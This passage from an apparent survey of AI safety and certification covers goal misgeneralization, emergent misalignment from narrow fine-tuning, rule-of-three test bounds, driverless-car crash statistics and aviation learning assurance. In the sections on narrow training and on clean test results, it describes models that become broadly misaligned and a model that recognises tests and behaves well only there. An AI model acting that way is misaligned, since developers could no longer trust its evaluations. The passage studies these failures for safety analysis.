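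Huang and colleagues cite Amodei and colleagues, who list robustness to distributional change as one of their concrete problems in AI safety. Amodei and colleagues want a model to often perform well on new inputs and to detect when it is performing badly. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. They attribute this error to unfamiliar inputs, but it would also fit the later definition of goal misgeneralization if the robot washed the pet competently.

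Ji and colleagues make learning under distribution shift one of the four main parts of alignment. They focus more on whether a system's objectives carry over to new conditions than on whether its capabilities do. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) traces misalignment to two causes, reward hacking and distributional shift. The alignment surveys use the engineers' term, but they are concerned with systems that keep working after the shift, whereas Huang and colleagues are concerned with systems that stop working.

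### Narrow training that spreads

Since 2025, researchers have studied a related failure in language models called *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on one narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. In the original experiment, the narrow task was writing code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depends on what the examples imply about their writer's intentions as well as on the flawed code itself.

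*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, was trained on risky financial data, its share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The pattern resembles CoinRun, since "give risky financial advice" and "give harmful advice" both fit the training examples and differ only on other inputs. It doesn't quite meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which assumes correct feedback in training, because the training examples here are harmful. It is also uncertain whether the models stay competent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially when different judges grade the same answers, and that the scoring doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.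 Its benchmark therefore pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one and also measures capability.

An input monitor would be little use here because it would flag nearly all later questions as unfamiliar if it compared them with the narrow training data, and hardly any if it compared them with the model's original training data.

In the persona study, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the broad misalignment, because bad examples from many subjects make "be harmful in general" a better explanation of the data. Variety helped in CoinRun because it separated the coin from the end of the level.

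The same study identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that carry something like a persona and were present before the narrow training. When the researchers blocked these directions throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to a model with no narrow training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This suggests that the training brought out a disposition the model already had. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

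### Does it help to talk about goals?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object to the word "goal". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls the evidence for goal misgeneralization "currently weak" and says that nobody can show conclusively that the systems in the examples learned a goal. Almost any behaviour fits some goal chosen afterwards. Shah and colleagues extend the term to an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. An engineer would call this a spurious correlation, and saying that the classifier's goal was to detect rulers adds nothing to that description. Shah and colleagues also concede that they deliberately designed many of their examples, and that their concept does not predict which goal a system will learn.

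The best reply is to use the supposed goal to predict behaviour that was not used to choose that goal. The permeable wall was a small example, because "go to the wall" predicted that the agent would stop there. Brown and Young (2026) did the same on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent pairs of objects from a set of 24 (276 pairs) and recorded which object it reached first.

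If an agent has stable preferences, one score per object should explain its choices, using the formula developers use to fit reward models to people's preferences. If three objects had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent would choose the higher-scored object 73% of the time in each neighbouring pair, and 88% of the time between the first and the last. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, although training had not required consistent choices between new objects.

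The preferences also depended on the agents' training history. Features that an agent learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences. Brown and Young could largely predict an agent's choices by applying a simple model to its training history.

Claims about goals are therefore testable, at least for small networks in mazes. A sceptic can still describe the scores as weights on shapes and colours, which would predict the same choices. Neither definition of goal misgeneralization implies anything more.

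For language models, the best predictions so far don't involve goals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training makes a model much worse on some questions than on others. They could predict the pattern from the model's internal activity on those questions before the training began.

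## Numerical risk targets and how much testing they demand

An authority has to know how often a system will fail, whether the cause is fog, a sticker or an unintended goal. Safety engineers therefore set a maximum rate for each kind of failure in advance, with lower rates for more serious failures. They can test directly whether a system meets the targets for milder failures, but testing for the worst ones would take longer than anyone has. The same arithmetic limits what AI developers can conclude from their own tests.

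### Where the targets come from

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that prevents continued safe flight and landing. Regulators want such failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in that time, each lasting about 90 minutes. This leads to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. Minor failures, such as the loss of the "No Entry" warning in Pai's example, may happen a million times as often.

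Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The public might not accept a driverless car that merely matched this rate. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it plausible that driverless cars should be required to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

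### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. After such a clean run, we can reject every value of $p$ that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

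After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000, so detecting 15,000 signs in a row would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, which is a practical test.

For a catastrophic aircraft failure, $3/n = 10^{-9}$ gives three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. The 115,000 years cited earlier from Bloomfield and Rushby is one billion hours without a failure, after which the chance of another billion without one is only about even.

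Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, did the calculation for cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its makers would need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

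Injuries are much easier to test for, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. The safer a car is, the longer it takes to measure its safety. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that accurate measurement may be impossible until many driverless cars are on the road.

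The rule also requires that the tests be a random sample of real use, that someone notice every failure, and that neither the system nor its surroundings change afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions very demanding even for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000.

### Ways round the arithmetic

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot show that software meets the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli found that every standard statistical method needs an infeasible amount of testing for targets between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often exceed what anyone can demonstrate. Standards partly reflect this limit. According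 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. Aviation authorities set failure probabilities for hardware, but for software they ask for more rigorous development instead.

Engineers have several ways to get by with less testing, each of which replaces test hours with an assumption.

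*Reliability growth models* extrapolate from the record of failures during development. If the gaps between failures lengthen as engineers fix bugs, the model uses that trend to predict the length of the next gap. The prediction assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli found that even with these models, the strictest targets require too much testing.

*Redundancy* uses two or more separately developed versions. As with the paired perception systems discussed earlier, the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which no feasible amount of testing can establish. For example, if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both versions, they fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the aviation target allows.

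*Prior evidence* is the approach Bloomfield and Rushby prefer. Let $c$ be the engineers' confidence, from studying the design and how people built it, that the system has no faults at all. If it does have faults, it fails in each hour with some unknown probability $q$. After $n$ clean hours, the chance of another $m$ clean hours is

$$\frac{c + (1-c)(1-q)^{n+m}}{c + (1-c)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

With $c = 0.95$ and $m = 10n$, this probability is at least 96% whatever the value of $q$. Without the prior confidence, the reasoning that gives even odds of another $n$ clean hours gives only a 9% chance of another $10n$. The method that uses the prior confidence is called conservative Bayesian inference because it assumes the worst possible $q$.

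Almost all of that 96% comes from the prior, since the formula guarantees 95% with no testing. The method therefore depends on whether 95% is a reasonable prior. It may be for conventional aircraft software, given the industry's record, but it isn't for a pedestrian detector. Developers expect a detector to make some errors, so $c$ is close to zero and the guarantee disappears.

*Bootstrapping* gathers the evidence over time. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so with the tenfold multiplier engineers need 10,000 failure-free test hours beforehand. The first year's record then supports the second year, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the safety researcher Koopman criticises this approach when it relies on test results and experience alone, but accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. Early passengers bear a higher estimated risk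 than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. Software updates are also a problem, because last year's record may come from a different system.

*Simulation* makes test miles cheap and can concentrate on dangerous moments. The robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator being realistic. The method also tests only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

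### What driverless fleets have shown by 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated ten years earlier. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

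In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a check from outside Waymo. The main obstacle to a fair comparison was that until June 2025 driverless fleets had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read accounts of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of them to the police. They then compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas.

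| Outcome | Source | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth reporting to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Any injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

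The counts in the Waymo rows are calculated from the company's published reductions. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own count, not uncertainty about the figures for human drivers, such as the correction for unreported injury crashes.

The reductions are too large for chance to explain, but part of the difference in injuries is unrelated to driving, because about half of the driverless cars in crashes have nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, in crashes above a set level of severity, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell just as much as injuries. This is a good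 reason to think that empty cars don't explain the whole result.

The comparison group also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that made a stricter comparison, with recent car models only. Bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for recent models and 92% lower than for all cars. These results can't be applied to other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

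Deaths are still the hardest outcome to judge. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a fatal crash separately. At that rate, human drivers would average about one in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none.

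Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. A record with none would now be real evidence that Waymo's cars are less prone to fatal crashes than human drivers, but even two would leave the question open. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It also pools data from all its software versions, so even a good result would describe their average and not necessarily the version now on the road.

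### Clean test results for AI models

Suppose an AI developer runs a model through 50,000 test episodes and sees no dangerous action. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous actions is $3/50{,}000$, or 0.006%. If people then use the model a billion times, the result is compatible with up to 60,000 dangerous actions. To lower the bound to one in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean episodes.

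Even the figure of 60,000 depends on favourable assumptions. If the program that checks the episodes detects only half of the dangerous actions, the bound doubles. If 1% of real uses are of a kind that the tests leave out, and the model acts dangerously in one in 100 of those, that alone adds 100,000 cases. Developers also tend to choose difficult test episodes, which is a sensible way to find failures but means that the episodes are not a random sample of use. A clean result on hard cases probably means a lower rate on ordinary ones, though no formula gives the size of the difference. And if the model can tell that it is in a test, the rule gives no bound on its behaviour elsewhere.

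A developer would then have to compare the bound with a tolerable rate, and most developers' safety policies don't contain such a rate. They usually set thresholds by capability, such as whether a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In safety engineering terms, it specifies the severity of the harm but not an acceptable frequency.

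Aviation similarly matches the rigour of software development to the severity of a failure, without stating a probability. But aviation has decades of flights in which that rigour has worked, while AI developers have no comparable record for their safeguards.

### Would a number for misalignment mean anything?

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks from artificial general intelligence might call for a target such as $10^{-12}$, a thousand times stricter than the one for aircraft. They call all such figures speculative and want more analysis of where AI risks belong on the scale. A numerical target is still useful because "low risk" may mean one in 100 to one reader and one in a million to another. Engineers can also divide a numerical target among several safeguards, as Pai does for his warning system, and check whether each could plausibly achieve its share. If the target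 were a rate per hour, demonstrating $10^{-12}$ would take some 340 million years of failure-free testing, so anyone who adopted it would have to rely on other evidence.

Engineers can give a probability that a conventional program has no faults, as a measure of their own confidence, even though the program either has a fault or doesn't. A probability that a particular model has a dangerous aim makes sense in the same way, but it is much less clear what evidence could support one. A sceptic can object that a failure rate describes something that happens repeatedly, whereas a catastrophe from misalignment might happen once, and there are no past cases to count.

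Imagine a developer who is 95% confident, before testing, that a model has no dangerous aim. The model then completes 50,000 episodes without a dangerous action. If a model with such an aim would reveal it in one episode in 10,000, it would get through all of them with a probability of only $0.9999^{50{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$. The developer's estimate of the risk should then fall from 5% to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.0067}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.0067} \approx 0.035\%.$$

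But if a misaligned model would recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, a clean result was certain whether or not the model was misaligned, and the estimate should stay at 5%. Two developers with identical test results could therefore honestly publish figures that differ by a factor of 140, only because they disagree about how a misaligned model behaves under test. An outsider could learn very little from either figure unless the developer stated that assumption next to it.

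## Design assurance for neural networks in aviation

Aviation authorities ask developers for evidence that they built their software with a rigour that matches the consequences of its failure, rather than for a failure probability. Engineers call this approach *design assurance*. Since 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and several industry groups have been working out an equivalent for neural networks.

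### Assurance levels and code coverage

DO-178C, the main guidance on aircraft software, has five levels. Higher levels require more checks, more independence between developers and checkers, and more thorough code testing.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition's separate effect on a decision, as well as everything required at level B |
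| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | Both outcomes of every decision, and every statement |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No code coverage required |
| E | None | No code coverage required |

A network can meet even the level A rule almost trivially. The only decision in its code may be whether a neuron's sum is positive. One image normally makes some sums positive and others negative, so a single test takes both branches. Replacing every weight with a random number would probably leave the coverage unchanged, because the weights are data, not code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, also note that one test case can achieve 100% coverage.

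### The W-shaped process

EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, on two reports published in March 2020 and May 2021. The reports introduced *learning assurance*, the planned work that gives an authority confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. EASA described the first report as a major step towards defining learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the current edition of the second report.

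Daedalean then applied the method to a landing aid for light aircraft, in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the landing aid. One network finds runways in a camera image, and a second measures the shape of the chosen runway. Conventional software uses that shape to calculate the aircraft's position and smooths the result over time. The system works only in daylight and good visibility, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from a hard-surfaced runway.

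EASA and Daedalean keep the two upper ends of the usual V, the requirements and their verification, and insert seven steps between them:

1. *Data management.* Engineers define the operating conditions, collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements, which also reveals whether those requirements are clear.
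2. *Learning process management.* Before training starts, the developers choose the performance measures, their target values and the network designs they will consider.
3. *Model training.* They train several models, compare them on the validation set and select one. They have no access to the test set.
4. *Learning process verification.* They evaluate the selected model on the test set and look for systematic errors.
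5. *Model implementation.* They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, for example by storing its weights less precisely.
6. *Inference model verification and integration.* They check that the converted model is still accurate, runs fast enough and works with the surrounding software.
7. *Independent data and learning verification.* They check that nobody misused the test set and that the data match the requirements.

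Steps 1 to 4 form the first V of the W, and steps 5 to 7 form the second. The process largely overlaps with Ashmore's four stages, but has a separate V for the move to new hardware. Cima and colleagues also correct wording in the first report that could suggest developers may use the test set while still choosing a model.

In March 2021, FAA researchers were present when the landing aid flew 18 approaches in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues report that it performed well and that they understood the causes of its failures.

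### What counts as enough data

The reports adapt their data requirements from an existing standard for aeronautical data, such as runway coordinates in a navigation system. The requirements for accuracy and completeness change most for machine learning.

For accuracy, label errors should be small and average to zero. The second condition is important because a consistent error is hard to detect. If every labeller marks the start of the runway two pixels too low, the network learns the same offset, and a test set labelled by the same people will not reveal it.

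To measure the completeness of the image data, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position measurements into ten equal intervals, which gives 1,000 combinations. About 700 of these (70%) contained at least one image. Most of the empty ones were dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach from well to one side. Altered or computer-generated images can fill these gaps, but they may differ from real ones. The data also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and contained too little bad weather. The coverage percentage means little without the size of the intervals, because a single interval per measurement would give 100%.

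EASA also asks for *representativeness*, meaning that conditions should be as common in the data as in operation. The mathematical guarantees depend on this. But dangerous conditions are then as rare in the data as they are in flight, so developers need to report results for them separately.

### A bound that is too loose to use

The most ambitious part of learning assurance is a guarantee about how the network will perform on new images. In a presentation on the first report, EASA (2020) called this guarantee a crucial characteristic of learning assurance. The guarantee requires a limit on the *generalization gap*, the difference between the error rate measured in development, $E_{\text{in}}$, and the error rate in operation, $E_{\text{out}}$.

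A textbook bound shows the difficulty. Suppose training selects one of $|F|$ possible networks using $n$ independent images. Then, except with a small probability $\delta$ that the images were misleading,

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|F| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A small network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so $\ln|F|$ is about 22 million. With a million training images, the square root is about 3.3. The bound therefore allows the error rate to rise by 330 percentage points, and since no error rate can exceed 100%, it guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 111 billion images, or almost 600 years of continuous flight at six images a second.

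The bound is loose because it has to hold even if training produces a network that has only memorised its images. Large networks have enough weights to do that, but in practice they usually generalise well. Some tighter bounds take account of how far a trained network can be compressed, but these are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for a network with a measured accuracy of 65%.

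They therefore rely mainly on the test set. The test images were not used to choose the network, so there is only one candidate to evaluate on them, and $\ln|F|$ is zero. With a million independent test images and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, the same formula gives a gap of only 0.3 percentage points. This bound is tight enough to use, although it does not explain why the network generalises.

The landing aid produces measurements rather than right or wrong answers, so Balduzzi and colleagues use a slightly different version. They divide each error by the uncertainty that the network itself reported. If the results follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average on the test set differs from the true average by at most

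$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\text{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\text{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)$ is about 4 when $\delta$ is $10^{-8}$. Assuming that $\sigma$ is no more than 5, a million images give a margin of about 0.029. One of the six quantities that the network estimates is the horizontal position of the point where the edges of the runway would meet. The average error was 0.284, so the true value should lie between 0.255 and 0.313. The network is slightly biased, and engineers can allow for that in the rest of the system.

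Balduzzi and colleagues describe this example as optimistic. They assumed that a test set of a million images would have given the same averages as their validation data. They also left out one runway on which the network was clearly biased, probably from too little training data. An authority would want to know about that runway in particular, since a pilot might land there.

The images also have to be independent. A million images at six a second represent 46 hours of flight. At 70 knots, a light aircraft takes about 90 seconds to fly the part of the approach the system covers, so these images would come from only about 1,900 approaches. If the errors within each approach were nearly identical, $n$ would effectively be 1,900 and the margin would grow to 0.66, more than twice the bias the engineers were trying to measure.

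### Monitoring in flight

Any such bound applies only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as the test images. Cima and colleagues therefore call this check essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data, and the landing aid includes an out-of-distribution detector.

The guarantee then depends on the detector. Suppose a share $u$ of the images in flight are unfamiliar, the detector misses a share $m$ of those, and the network gets every missed one wrong. This raises the error rate by at most $u \times m$. If 1% of images are unfamiliar and the detector misses one in five, it can raise the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap that a million test images allow. Developers can estimate $m$ for the unfamiliar images they think of testing, but they have no good way to estimate either number for conditions nobody anticipated.

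The network also estimates the uncertainty of each measurement, so that the conventional software can give less weight to doubtful ones. Balduzzi and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual errors. The system combines several networks, and their combined estimates of uncertainty were too high. That is safer than overconfidence, but the researchers had expected networks of the same design to agree more closely, and they suspect that the models may be unstable.

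### Two wider reviews

DEEL, a research project in France and Québec whose members include Airbus, Thales and Renault, published a white paper in March 2021 called *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Its certification working group identified seven main challenges:

- assessing risk with probabilities when a component's errors are statistical;
- resilience, the ability to keep operating after an error or fault;
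- specifiability, meaning whether requirements can describe the task correctly and completely;
- the quality and representativeness of data;
- explainability;
- robustness to abnormal or slightly altered inputs;
- verifiability, meaning whether anyone can check that the system meets its requirements.

Balduzzi and colleagues consider the white paper's findings compatible with the EASA and Daedalean reports. The W-shaped process helps most with data quality and verification, which have their own steps. It helps less with specifiability, because its first step assumes that engineers can already describe the operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds the same weakness in EASA's later framework, which gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the network.

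Tambon and colleagues took a broader view, sorting 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 into six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification (proposals for the approval process itself). They found a lot of enthusiasm for the subject, but little variety in the data sets and types of model, and researchers mostly studied the six topics separately. They called for closer links between universities and industry.

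That separation is a practical problem for a company seeking approval. The landing aid's engineers have to show that the network is accurate, that its uncertainty estimates are sound and that the detector catches unfamiliar images, and each result depends on the others. A method that works alone on a standard set of small photographs may not work as part of such an argument. In the joint projects with Daedalean, a regulator and a manufacturer examined the same product, which is an example of the closer links that Tambon and colleagues wanted.

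### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA classifies AI by how much human involvement remains. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. A Level 1 system could still need a high assurance level if a wrong suggestion could cause a pilot to crash.

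| Document | Date | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance | Levels 1 and 2, machine learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules | Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Published for comment | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Due 31 December 2026 | Draft in late October | Machine learning at assurance levels C and D |

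EASA states that Issue 2 is not definitive guidance, but companies can already use it to prepare an application. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Issue 2's objectives include testing on independent data, showing that converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade it, and providing quantifiable generalization bounds. As the landing example shows, an applicant would currently have to meet that last objective mainly with a large test set.

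NPA 2025-07 would turn this approach into regulation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes the NPA as a generic framework that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards such requirements. EASA says Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

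ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint standard is intended to let manufacturers follow one method in Europe and North America. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE also plans three supporting reports for June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning.

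The FAA, by contrast, is working from individual applications towards general rules. Its first example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Tambon and colleagues could not find an approved method in 2020, but one now exists for this learned function, although the function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision.

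### What the rules leave out

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and will exclude networks at assurance levels A and B. The committee behind ED-324 also could not agree on guidance for those levels. EASA's later proposals cover more techniques, but adding a technique to a framework does not provide the evidence needed to use it where a failure could be catastrophic.

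These limits rule out some of the most valuable uses. Balduzzi and colleagues consider using their landing aid to advise a pilot or to guide an aircraft with nobody on board to take over. In the second case, an undetected error could cause a crash, which would normally put the system at one of the two excluded levels. A company can't avoid the restriction by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system, because the network must still meet the full requirements of its assigned level. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency's 2025 proposal does aim to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

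### Does the process only certify paperwork?

A company could complete all seven steps, file every document and still have a poor network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has raised a similar concern about the draft of ED-324, which it thinks puts too much emphasis on model development and too little on evaluating the model in the finished system. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the model's precision, the likely size of its errors, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions.

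EASA's documents don't address the objection directly, but they suggest a reply. EASA (2026) says that authorities should consider the parts of its framework together, not as separate checklists. It recommends asking for test evidence from normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and checking how operators will detect worsening performance in service. The W-shaped process also includes two evaluations of the model itself, one after training and one on the aircraft's hardware.

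The reply is fair but doesn't show that following the process makes a network safe. Learning assurance lacks the long flight record that supports conventional software methods, so an authority has less reason to accept good procedure in place of measured performance.

Measurement alone would not be enough either. If a network processes a million independent test images without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in a million images, by the rule of three. At six images a second, that would be one serious error in about 15 hours of operation, whereas the usual limit for a major failure on an airliner is about one in 100,000 flight hours. The conventional software around the network therefore has to ignore isolated errors. This works only if the errors are isolated, and they were not on the runway that Balduzzi and colleagues left out of their example.

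## Foundation models in vehicles, robots and other embodied agents

A runway detector has a single task, so its engineers can state what a correct answer is. This is much harder for a foundation model that interprets whole scenes, takes spoken instructions and plans what to do. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the carmakers Xiaomi and Li Auto have already added vision-language models, which process images and text together, to their cars through software updates. Similar models can control a robot's arms directly. Developers call this "embodied AI", a term that *Embodied AI* (2025) describes as partly a marketing technique, since engineers have studied robot safety for decades.

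### How a command becomes a movement

If someone tells a kitchen robot to put the red cup in the sink, a *vision-language-action model* can carry out the command using three parts, which Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. A visual encoder turns each camera image into lists of numbers, one list for each patch of the image. A language model combines these with the words of the command and, in many systems, the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder converts the result into movements, such as shifting the gripper two centimetres to the left. Some decoders pick movements from a fixed list, much as a language model picks words. With 256 options for a range of 10 centimetres, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. Other decoders produce continuous values, which allows faster control.

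The model gives a probability for each possible next action $a_t$:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l),$$

where $v$ stands for the images so far, $s$ for the positions of the joints, $l$ for the command and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Most developers train these models by imitation. They record people steering robots through tasks and minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l)$$

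over the recorded actions. An action to which the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.3. Harm doesn't appear in the formula, so this training makes a robot careful only to the extent that its demonstrators were.

Many models plan a series of movements from one image and complete them before processing the next. This makes the motion smoother, but a robot that makes 25 movements a second and plans 25 at a time does not respond to new images for a second, long enough for a child to walk more than a metre. Small errors also add up. If each movement independently has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, all the movements in a 500-movement task will be acceptable only 61% of the time.

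### Where the earlier concepts break down

The operational design domain of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, can be stated in one sentence. Developers can still restrict a car with a foundation model to certain roads and weather, but they can't list everything a passenger might say to it. A household robot has to work in kitchens its developers have never seen. Customers want this flexibility, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) names generalisation and adaptability as the main advantages of foundation models over networks built for one task.

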